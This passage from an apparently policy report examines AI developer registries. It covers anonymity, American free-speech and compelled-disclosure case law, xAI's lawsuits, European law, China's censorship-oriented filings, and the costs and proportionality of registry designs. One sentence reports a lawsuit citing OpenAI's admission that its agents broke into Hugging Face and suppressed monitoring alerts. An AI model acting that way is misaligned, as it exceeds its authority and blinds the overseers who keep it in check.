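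A confidential register doesn't solve the problem for developers who publish anonymously, because they would still have to name themselves to the state. New York's compute and revenue tests currently exclude nearly all of them, but the 2024 design could reach some through its lower threshold for models that make cyber-attacks easier. Those developers would have to give a legal name and address or break the law, and some would stop publishing or move their work to a foreign website. Whether they have a right to anonymity as speakers is a separate legal question.

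What the state needs from such a developer depends on the purpose. An official with an urgent question about a model needs only an address that somebody reads, which could be a pseudonymous email account. The old email notice for published encryption code required about as little. To collect a fine or start a lawsuit, the state needs a real person or company.

One compromise would let a pseudonymous developer appoint a lawyer or commercial agent, much as companies name agents to accept legal papers. The register would show the pseudonym and the agent's address. The agent would pass on officials' questions and keep a record of the developer's real name, which the state could obtain only with a court order.

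This would suit a developer who fears harassment more than one who fears the state. It would also cost money, which a volunteer might not want to spend on a model that earns nothing. A criminal could give a false name unless the law made agents check identity documents. But agents who did so would hold copies of their clients' passports, creating another set of files that could be stolen.

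## Does compulsory registration violate freedom of speech?

American courts protect people who speak anonymously. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled for Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. A programmer who releases models under a pseudonym could cite her case to challenge a requirement to register under a legal name, but would first have to show that releasing a model is more like handing out a leaflet than selling a machine.

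The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech, and it protects companies as well as people. Developers could challenge a compulsory register by arguing that releasing a model is speech, so the state may not make them file a form first. They could also argue that the form itself is compelled speech, because it makes them state facts or opinions they would rather keep to themselves. This second argument would apply even if releasing a model is not speech.

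### Are code and model weights speech?

The closest precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption exports. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, as mathematicians use equations. They also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

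Bernstein's victory is a weak precedent. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion within months so a larger bench could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before that bench ruled. The original panel had also limited its holding to source code that people can read, and said it was not declaring all software expressive.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) still binds courts in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code online for a course. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing such code but said he would need a licence for an electronic version. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government has more freedom to regulate code than a pamphlet because code also makes a computer do things. The judges sent the case back to the lower court without deciding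 whether the export rules violated the First Amendment.

The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). It accepted that code was speech but upheld an order that stopped a magazine publisher from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

Model weights are harder to compare to a leaflet, because nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers the way a programmer reads source code. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. In a 2026 suit against Colorado, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued that a model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). No American appeals court appears to have decided the point. A court that followed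 *Junger* would probably give published weights some protection but still let the state regulate what people can do with them.

Developers who give their weights away therefore have the best claim to be speakers. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access isn't publishing the model, so it would have to argue that the chatbot's answers are its speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept a similar argument at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death.

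### Registering before speaking

Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, rules that stop people from speaking until an official allows it. Supporters of registration can reply that it doesn't require permission, because officials must accept every complete entry. Two Supreme Court cases suggest that this reply isn't enough.

In 1943 Texas required paid union organisers to get a card from the secretary of state before they recruited members. The secretary had to issue a card to any organiser who gave his name, union and credentials. R. J. Thomas, president of the United Auto Workers, deliberately addressed a meeting near Houston without one and invited workers to join. A court sentenced him to three days in jail and a $100 fine. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the sentence by five votes to four, holding that a state may not make people register before they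 give a public speech in support of a lawful cause.

The second case came from Stratton, an Ohio village of fewer than 300 people. The village required anyone promoting a cause door to door to fill in a form and carry a permit, which the mayor's office issued routinely and for free. Jehovah's Witnesses sued, and in *Watchtower v. Stratton* (2002) the Court struck the rule down by eight votes to one. The justices worried about canvassers who wanted to stay anonymous, people who objected on principle to asking for a permit, and anyone who decided on the spot to knock on a neighbour's door.

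Both opinions left room for rules about commerce. The majority in *Thomas* wrote that a state may require a speaker to register or identify himself once he starts collecting money. In *Watchtower*, the Court suggested that Stratton's rule might have survived if it had covered only commercial activity and fundraising. In *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court also allowed Congress to make paid lobbyists register and disclose who paid them.

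New York's register fits this exception well. It covers only companies whose corporate groups have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and nobody trains a frontier model spontaneously. The 2024 American design by McKernon and colleagues is easier to attack, because it could make a hobbyist give up anonymity before publishing a free model.

Officials could also turn a filing into a request for permission by calling it incomplete. In New York, DIGIT, the state's AI office, decides what a statement must contain. The New York State Senate's published text of Section 1428 gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a filing, but it also sets no deadline for pointing out what is missing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censors, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and quick review by a judge. DIGIT could remove most of the danger by treating every statement as complete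 unless it named a missing item within, say, ten days.

The fee is a smaller problem. The Court has let a state charge marchers for the cost of administering and policing a parade, but has not let a city tax people who sell religious books door to door. New York's charge covers only the cost of its scheme, so it looks more like the parade fee.

A ban on using unregistered models would also affect people who want to receive speech. In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold back mail from abroad that officials classed as communist propaganda, unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued when officials detained his copy of *Peking Review*. Returning the card took almost no effort, but in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Supreme Court unanimously struck the rule down, partly because people might be afraid to tell the government that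 they wanted such material.

An American business barred from using DeepSeek's weights because DeepSeek had not registered would be worse off than Lamont, who could get his mail by returning a card. But the postal law singled out mail for its political content, whereas a compute threshold doesn't depend on a model's output. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices accepted that the government had a reason unrelated to content, namely the data the app collected on 170 million American users. A ban on unregistered foreign models would have a fair chance of surviving if Congress could give a similar reason.

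### What may the state make a company say?

The form raises a separate problem because it compels disclosure. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three tests that courts apply to compelled disclosure. The table adds a fourth, exacting scrutiny, which the Supreme Court has applied to donor lists.

| Test | Where courts have used it | What the state must show |
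|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech outside commerce | The rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass. |
| Exacting scrutiny | Lists of donors or members | The demand is closely related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. |
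| *Zauderer* | Disclosures by businesses | The disclosure is factual, uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws pass. |

*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) was about a lawyer in Ohio who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require him to add that they might still owe costs. The extra words were true, and without them the advertisement could mislead.

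The Court was less willing to uphold disclosure requirements in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed centres that counselled women against abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The notice was accurate, but a majority of five did not consider abortion an uncontroversial subject. They also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centres post a notice saying only that they were unlicensed, because the state had not shown that the notice addressed a real problem and its rules on size and languages were too burdensome.

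Lower courts have since extended this reasoning to scientific disputes. Sokhansanj and Arnold write that these courts have blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and about the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a notice about radiation from mobile phones. Reuters' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’* reports that an internet trade group sued the state in November 2026 over a law that makes social media sites display a health warning written by officials. A registration form doesn't put the state's words on a company's product, so it is easier to defend than a compulsory label.

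*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) suggests that making a registration form confidential does not avoid the problem. California required charities to tell the attorney general, in confidence, who their largest donors were, but nearly 2,000 of the forms had ended up on the state's public website. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three, mainly because the state collected names from tens of thousands of charities and hardly ever used them to open an investigation. Officials could have asked for a charity's list when they suspected fraud. An AI developer's investors have a weaker claim to anonymity than donors to a political cause, but a registrar should still be able to explain how it uses each fact it collects from companies it has no reason to suspect.

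Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 concern the reporting requirements most similar to AI filings. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges applied strict scrutiny because the reports required companies to take positions on highly controversial political topics. They suggested that the state could still require a company to disclose its existing policies. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made online businesses assess the risk that children would see harmful material on their services. The reports would have gone to the attorney general in confidence, but the judges found that the First Amendment still applied.

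### xAI's challenge in California

xAI is now testing these precedents on an AI disclosure law. California's AB 2013 has required developers since January 2026 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the data, the amount, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, points out that the law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It is not a registration law, but it makes developers publish much of what a fuller register would collect.

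On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes his opinion at length. xAI had argued that California really wanted to influence its models' views by exposing biased data. Bernal found nothing in the law's text to support this. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from certain medical data before relying on it. Because the summaries help people compare products, he treated them as commercial speech.

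He then chose the *Central Hudson* test over the less strict *Zauderer* test, noting that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. California won at that stage, but he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, for instance by proving that the summaries are of little use to customers or that the law requires more than it needs to.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed sceptical of the appeal and cited recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and its ruling will decide only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

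Not all free-speech advocates side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which often sues governments over speech, filed a brief supporting California. In that brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems, and that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This looks more like a trade-secret complaint than a speech one, and xAI has made a separate property claim on that basis.

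If the court applied strict scrutiny broadly, other disclosure laws could be struck down too. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists New York's RAISE Act among those at risk. Ninth Circuit rulings don't bind courts in New York, but judges there would read them closely. A lawyer whose group supports California told Transformer that the courts would probably favour the state.

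### Three fields on one form

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary Texas developer, objected to every field on its registration form. It would probably lose its challenge to the name and address fields. Nobody disputes this information, Larkspur has already given it to Texas, and officials need it to reach the company in an emergency. Requiring it should pass both *Central Hudson* and *Zauderer*. An individual who published a free model under a pseudonym would have a better case, because his name is what he wants to keep out of his speech.

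Test results are a harder case. Under the 2024 design, Larkspur might report that its model, Finch, completed 12 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. That is a fact, even if experts disagree about what it means for real networks. If Larkspur instead had to declare whether Finch was "dangerous to critical infrastructure", it could compare that declaration to the cancer warnings that courts have blocked. A compulsory test chosen by officials would fall somewhere in between, because the choice of test can make the same model look weak or strong.

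Keeping the results confidential both helps and harms the state's case. The burden on Larkspur's speech is smaller because it doesn't have to tell customers that its product can attack a network. But Bernal treated California's summaries as commercial speech because customers could use them, and customers can't see confidential results. The state would have to rely on public safety instead. This is a stronger interest than consumer curiosity, which Bernal noted is generally not enough on its own, but the registrar would need to show that its staff use the results.

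A developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk is the disclosure most open to challenge. California defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Mondaq. Larkspur can only say how likely Finch is to contribute to one by making predictions and judgements that its own engineers may dispute. The Ninth Circuit objected to the child-safety reports because businesses had to "opine" on risk in them.

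The comparison is imperfect because those reports made companies decide which lawful speech was harmful to children, whereas estimating whether Finch could help to make a pathogen doesn't require taking a political side. Wording could also make a large difference. A company would have to give an opinion to answer "How likely is Finch to cause a catastrophe?", but if told to "Attach any assessment you have carried out", it would only have to disclose what it had done, much as if it were asked for its existing policies. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, and not to make companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue.

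New York's registration statement contains only the first of these fields, so a court could strike down the law's separate duties to report tests and risk assessments but uphold the register.

### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes a memo giving the task force's main grounds for suing, including state interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal rules.

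The Justice Department's first court challenge was to a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI had sued over the law in April 2026, which required developers to disclose how they assessed and reduced the risk of discrimination. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that xAI called these disclosures compelled speech and said the law would force it to change its chatbot Grok's answers to suit the state's views. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* notes that the department's claim was about equal protection rather than speech. Colorado replaced the law in May, before a court ruled on either claim.

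In August the department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on software that generates fake nude images of people. A judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI has appealed. The ban restricts what a model may produce, so the case will have little bearing on compulsory registration.

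According to Mondaq, the federal government may next challenge the disclosures required by New York's RAISE Act as compelled speech, although no such suit had been reported by the end of November 2026. Congress could also override state laws by statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar new state duties on risk transparency and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

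If the federal government won a ruling that state-required safety filings are compelled speech, a national register would also become harder to defend, because the First Amendment limits Congress as well as the states. A ruling that only Congress may regulate frontier developers would not have this effect.

### Article 10 in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and impart information. Governments may restrict it if the restriction has a basis in law, serves a listed aim such as public safety or preventing crime, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights interprets the last condition as requiring a pressing social need and a proportionate response. It examines prior restraints with particular care but does not ban them outright, and it gives governments more room to regulate commercial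 speech than political speech.

In *Gawęda v. Poland* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Polish law that required publishers to register the titles of periodicals with a court. Polish judges had refused two titles, one of which called Germany Poland's thousand-year-old enemy, because they considered them "in conflict with reality". The European Court found a violation of freedom of expression because the law did not make clear that a title could be refused on such grounds. It did not object to the registration of periodicals as such.

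European law also gives less protection to people who want to stay silent. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), the court left open whether Article 10 includes a right not to speak and said it would have to consider the question case by case. A company in Europe therefore can't rely on the detailed American tests for compelled disclosure.

A challenge to the EU's notification duty would go first to EU courts, which apply a similar right in the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The duty would probably survive because the AI Act states the compute threshold in numbers, the filing is short, and a developer may release its model without waiting for the European Commission's approval. The Commission has more discretion when designating smaller models, but the Act lists the factors it must weigh, and a developer can ask a court to review the decision.

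### How a register serves censorship in China

China's generative AI rules require services to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A company has to show how it will enforce these rules before officials accept its filing and its chatbot can launch.

A technical document issued by China's information-security standards committee in February 2024 shows how detailed the process is. It calls for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it is not supposed to answer, and no more than 5 per cent of another set on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes. To pass, a company's chatbot therefore has to discuss politics in an acceptable way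 rather than avoid the subject.

The older register of recommendation algorithms is less explicit. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) infer that the confidential self-assessment might cover control of public expression, because some registered algorithms identify and remove illegal content. They argue that the register reinforces the Communist Party's role as the final judge of what counts as a risk.

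The Chinese procedure is useful to censors because officials decide what the content rules mean, they can stop a service from launching, and a company can't expect an independent court to overrule them on a political question. New York's directory has none of these features, because a statement of names and addresses contains nothing for an official to censor. But Sheehan and Du describe the early Chinese register as a framework on which regulators could build further demands, even though ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to officials in metaphors. An office that is allowed to add fields to its own form could expand its demands in the same way.

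### Could officials use a register against companies they dislike?

Officials can put pressure on a company even if they have no power to refuse entries. In the 1950s and 1960s, a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban a book, but it told distributors in its letters that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done in response. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was censorship.

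A more recent case involved New York's Department of Financial Services, which now runs the state's register. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, then head of the department, of pressing insurers to drop the association because it supported gun rights. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this would violate the First Amendment if the association could prove it. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time. An AI company with a good case might similarly get a useful ruling years later but no damages.

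The worry is no longer hypothetical for AI developers. The US Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Tom's Hardware cites this case alongside a warning from Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, about the "potential weaponization" of the federal scheme for early access to models against companies in conflict with the administration. The Pentagon did not need a register to label Anthropic, but a register would give officials smaller ways to disadvantage a company, such as accepting a short answer from a rival but calling a similar one from Anthropic incomplete.

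Governments can use registration itself as a punishment. Under a 2012 Russian law, organisations that received foreign money and took part in loosely defined political activity had to register as "foreign agents" and put the label on their publications. From 2014 the justice ministry could add them without their consent. In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for 73 organisations, finding that the law violated their freedom of association. An AI register would give officials similar discretion if a minister could add any model he called "dangerous", but not if it listed every model above a published compute threshold.

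Companies also worry that officials will use their own statements against them. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. An attorney general who acts on an admitted failure is doing his job, but other developers may write vaguer reports in response. A legislature could forbid officials to use a registration entry as the sole basis for a penalty, but should let them investigate what it reveals.

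Other safeguards would make unfair treatment easier to spot. The law could require the registrar to give written reasons whenever it calls an entry incomplete, and let the developer appeal quickly to a judge. It could also forbid the registrar to ask about a model's political views. That ban would have to apply whoever was in power. Critics accused Colorado of imposing a progressive ideology, and the Trump administration has told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its own standard of neutrality. The registrar could also publish every fine with the facts behind it, so that a company that suspected retaliation could look for a rival that had made the same mistake without being fined. With perhaps a dozen developers on the list, though, it might not find one.

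## Which registry design is proportionate to the risk?

A register can survive every court challenge and still cost more than it is worth. Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere weigh such measures with a test called proportionality. Lord Reed, a judge on the UK Supreme Court, put it as four questions in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013):

- Legitimate aim: does the aim matter enough to justify limiting somebody's rights?
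- Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the aim?
- Necessity: could the state have used a less intrusive measure without seriously weakening the aim?
- Balance: do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected?

The Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. Nobody disputed that the aim was important, but five of the nine judges held the order disproportionate, because other Iranian banks could have provided the same services and the Treasury had not justified singling out Bank Mellat. A developer could make a similar complaint if it had to register and a rival with an equally capable model did not. Its case would be weaker, since a compute threshold applies to every developer and registering is a much smaller burden than losing access to British financial firms.

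American courts have no general test of this kind, though some of their free-speech tests ask similar questions. Policy analysts usually compare costs and benefits in money. When they can't measure the benefit, they can ask how large it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

required cut in the yearly chance of a disaster = yearly cost ÷ damage from the disaster

A register that cost $10 million a year would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, or of a $100 billion disaster by a hundredth of a percentage point. Anyone can therefore justify almost any register by imagining a big enough disaster. The necessity question guards against this because it requires comparing each design with the next cheaper one, rather than with no register.

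The registry's aim also has to be specific. Any field on the form could be justified if the aim is "to monitor AI", but an official who has to warn hospitals within a day that a model can attack their networks can tell which facts she needs and leave out the rest.

### What New York will spend and charge

Press reports put New York's budget for carrying out the RAISE Act at $10.4 million, which Finance.ua reports will pay for computer systems and staff. But the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026-27 Adopted Budget Report* lists the $10.4 million as funding for DIGIT, the state's new AI office, as a whole. Governor Hochul had asked for $21.2 million, and the legislature cut that by about half.

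DIGIT has a wider remit over digital safety, with the RAISE Act as its first task, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. Its work on the Act also includes incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, so the register probably accounts for a small part of the budget. But WRFA reports that existing staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services are also working on the Act, and the $10.4 million may not include their time. Some of the money will also be one-time spending on setting up systems.

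Developers will eventually pay. Section 1428, as the New York State Senate publishes it, lets the department recover the direct and indirect costs of administering the whole Act from large frontier developers. It sets no dollar amount. Suppose the department charged the full $10.4 million to eight registrants in equal shares. The number of registrants is an assumption, since the state has not published a list:

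$10.4 million ÷ 8 = $1.3 million each

For Larkspur, the imaginary Texas developer, that is 0.13 per cent of its group's revenue of $1.02 billion. If the department instead split the cost in proportion to group revenue, and the eight groups together took in $1.5 trillion, Larkspur would owe about $7,000. The $1.5 trillion is also an assumption, but it is plausible if the groups include the largest technology companies.

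How the cost is split affects compliance as well as fairness. A developer caught after a year off the register owes up to $365,000 in penalties plus its unpaid share. With an equal share of $1.3 million, hiding would save money on average if the chance of getting caught was below 78 per cent. With a share of $7,000, the chance would have to be below 2 per cent. These sums leave out damage to a company's reputation, which would deter most large developers anyway, but an equal split gives the smallest registrants a reason to hide that they wouldn't have if they only had to fill in the form.

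The paperwork costs much less. When the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly federal reports in 2024, it estimated they would take about 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If ten companies had filed, each would have spent an average of 500 hours a year, or $75,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. New York's form is much shorter. Even if Larkspur's lawyers needed 20 hours to trace the owners, the cost would be $3,000 at the same rate.

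Developers also worry about repeating the work in several states. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) quotes a White House official complaining of "a patchwork of conflicting state laws." State laws do conflict on other duties. States set different deadlines for incident reports, and Illinois will also require independent audits, as The Paypers notes. Registering in a second state would add little work if that state accepted a copy of the same form.

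### A public list of large developers

New York's design gives officials a list of the companies with the heaviest duties and three contacts at each. It suits that modest purpose. The companies bear nearly all the cost, and they spend far more on the fee than on completing the form.

An official could compile much of the list without a registration law by reading the news for an afternoon and noting the contact address that each developer must publish with its transparency report. But a general inbox may go unread at night, and she might not learn from the news that a little-known company had passed $500 million in revenue. The legislature could instead have required each large developer to send DIGIT three names with its safety framework. That would collect the same information under another heading, so there is hardly any lighter alternative to registration.

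The list as a whole is proportionate, but requiring five years of former owners is unnecessary, since a year or two would be enough. Splitting the costs equally would also be unnecessary, because the department could recover the same total by splitting them by revenue.

### A confidential file on each frontier model

The state could also keep a private file on every frontier model, with its size, training compute and test results. Unlike New York's list, these files would let officials check whether several companies' models shared a dangerous ability, or count the firms that a new threshold would cover.

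The file would be worth stealing, and it would cost more than the list. If it took as long to prepare as the federal reports, ten developers would together spend $750,000 a year on it. Suppose the state also hired ten people who could interpret safety tests, at $200,000 each including overheads. The file would then cost $2.75 million a year more than the list, and would break even if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by about 0.28 percentage points. There is no evidence yet on whether it would.

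In their 2024 report, McKernon and colleagues recommend that regulators ask only for facts they can clearly link to one of the registry's goals. They warn that overly detailed or frequent reports could slow development, discourage developers from complying and require more staff than the agency can afford.

Some registry fields are easy to justify. Officials need a model's name, its status and a contact in advance, because they can't ask about a model they have never heard of. They also need a range for its compute. A short summary of tests for dangerous abilities is worth having on file, because officials may need to compare ten models in one day during an emergency.

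Other fields in the 2024 design could wait, because officials rarely need a model's architecture, the capacity of its hardware or the developer's monitoring plan until something has gone wrong. The law could require developers to keep these documents ready and hand them over within, say, 24 hours of a request. The EU already collects technical documentation only when its AI Office asks for it. A dishonest developer could alter its documents after receiving a request, but it could also have filed misleading ones at registration.

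A supporter of lighter rules might go further and replace the file with better publication. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. For models on sale, better publication would achieve most of what the file does. Developers already publish many test results, and a legislature could require them to add a compute range to the same document.

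Publication works badly for models that a company uses only internally and for test results that describe an unfixed weakness. Confidential files are therefore most justified for unreleased models, which the 2024 design leaves out. New York's quarterly summaries cover the risks of internal use, so the state could add a model's name, compute range and test summary to them instead of creating a separate filing.

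### A public file with a stamp

Making the whole file public would bring in more people to check it. In 2018 Global Witness, a campaign group, checked Britain's public register of company owners and found more than 4,000 listed owners under the age of two. Officials had accepted those entries. Outsiders could find similar errors in an AI registry, for instance by noticing that a developer's compute figure was too low for the model's size and training data.

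Developers would have to give up trade secrets under this design, and other people might be harmed if an attacker learned from a test report how to get round a model's safeguards. The stamp would also harm buyers who took it as proof of safety. The state would have to explain the stamp to the public and pursue companies that faked it.

A much smaller public entry would serve most of the same purposes. It could show:

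- the developer and the model's name;
- the release date;
- a range for training compute;
- the date when the developer last confirmed the entry.

A researcher could still spot a missing model or an implausible range, and a buyer could still check whether a model was registered, without either needing a stamp. A full public file would help, since outside readers do find errors, but it isn't necessary.

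Outsiders cannot check test results kept in a secret file, and no redesign fully solves this. A legislature could let a few independent researchers read the files under a duty of confidence. In New York, they could work at the new centre at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, about five times DIGIT's budget for the year.

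### Registering every released model and banning the rest

None of the main proposals goes this far. Hadfield and colleagues would cover only models more capable than GPT-4, and McKernon and colleagues say they want to avoid filling the register with thousands of low-risk models. Under their plan, customers would not have to check a model below the thresholds. The extreme version is still worth testing, because legislators may drift towards it if they try to close every gap in coverage.

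If every model had to be registered, an unlisted model would always be unlawful, so officials would know where to look. But Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models. If each took an hour to register, developers would spend two million hours, 400 times what the Commerce Department expected for the federal reports. Reviewing each entry for five minutes would take officials about 167,000 hours, enough to occupy more than 90 people for a year.

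Most of the models missing from the registry would also be harmless. If one developer in a hundred forgot to file or had abandoned an old project, 20,000 models would be unlisted for reasons unrelated to crime. Investigators would be better off with a short list, where any missing model would be worth investigating.

The ban would extend the compliance work to customers. McKernon and colleagues defend customer checks partly because public enforcement depends on how many inspectors a government can pay for. They compare customer checks to the checks banks make on new clients and to E-Verify, which American employers use to confirm that a person may work in the country. Those checks rely on identity documents, which models don't have, and a model's digital fingerprint is easy to change. If a million businesses each spent an hour a year checking their models, that would add a million hours,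 half the time that developers spent on filing.

Requiring every model to be registered, and banning the use of unregistered ones, does little about the users who worry officials most. A gang with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model would ignore the ban, while a hospital that depended on an unregistered model would have to switch it off. Registering only models above a threshold, and officially testing the most capable open models, would address more of the danger with far less burden. Universal registration fails the tests of necessity and balance, and partly fails the test of suitability. A court would probably also find the ban harder to uphold than any other part of a register.

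The narrower ban that McKernon and colleagues propose would be easy to follow, because with only a few dozen models above the threshold, a company could check the public list in a minute. The ban would put more pressure on unregistered developers than a fine would, but it could cut off useful foreign models. A state could first apply the ban to its own purchases, then extend it to companies that resell access only if large developers were still missing from the register a year later. McKernon and colleagues would give businesses six to twelve months to learn about the ban before it applied to them.

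### Remedies that conflict

Most complaints about registers have an obvious remedy, but many of these remedies make another complaint worse.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it makes worse | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold | Coverage of efficient and open-weight models | More researchers and start-ups have to file and share the cost | Ask newcomers for a one-page notice, and charge only large companies |
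| Publish more of each entry | Outsiders' ability to check it | Exposure of personal data, trade secrets and weaknesses | Publish ranges and dates; keep owners and test details private |
| Give registered models a stamp | Buyers' ability to recognise them | False confidence in them | A searchable list |
| Exempt universities | Research that poses little danger | Loopholes for companies that work through a university | Exempt models until release, and keep incident reporting for all |
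| Require filing before training | Warning time, and coverage of internal models | The accuracy of entries, since nobody yet knows what the model can do | A short notice first and test results later |
| Raise the fines | Compliance by companies that want to hide | Fear of honest mistakes | Scale fines to turnover and excuse a first late filing |
| Charge registrants for the scheme | The state's finances | The incentive to register | Divide the cost by revenue |

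Resolving one of these conflicts can create another. Suppose a legislature lowers its threshold from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24 to cover more open-weight models. The lower threshold also covers some university projects, so the legislature exempts universities. Companies then start funding models at universities, so the legislature adds a rule on who paid for the computing time and hires inspectors to enforce it. Each change addresses a fair complaint, but together they make the scheme much more burdensome, and DeepSeek may still not have filed.

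The legislature would do better to choose a remedy that doesn't create new problems to fix. It could have the government test open-weight models, which would cover foreign models without requiring researchers to file anything. Taxpayers would pay for the testing, but they may think this fair because they would benefit from the warnings. Alternatively, New York's revenue test could be dropped for the contact form alone. A handful of young companies would then have to provide names and addresses, and the change wouldn't affect any university that the compute threshold didn't already cover.

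Any registry design involves some unavoidable choices. If officials need the details of an unfixed weakness in a model, those details have to be kept from the public. The right threshold for registration also depends on which harms a legislature fears most.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

Ziosi and colleagues write that legislators who act too early may entrench a policy that doesn't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Acting too early does less harm if legislators expect to revise the law.

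Registry rules could be reviewed regularly, like the pathogen programme's list of dangerous microbes, which federal law requires officials to review at least every two years. In New York, DIGIT will recommend changes to the RAISE Act in its annual report. California's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the definitions in the state's frontier AI law, including its thresholds. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without new legislation. A legislature could also require a review after a specific event, such as a doubling in the number of registered models.

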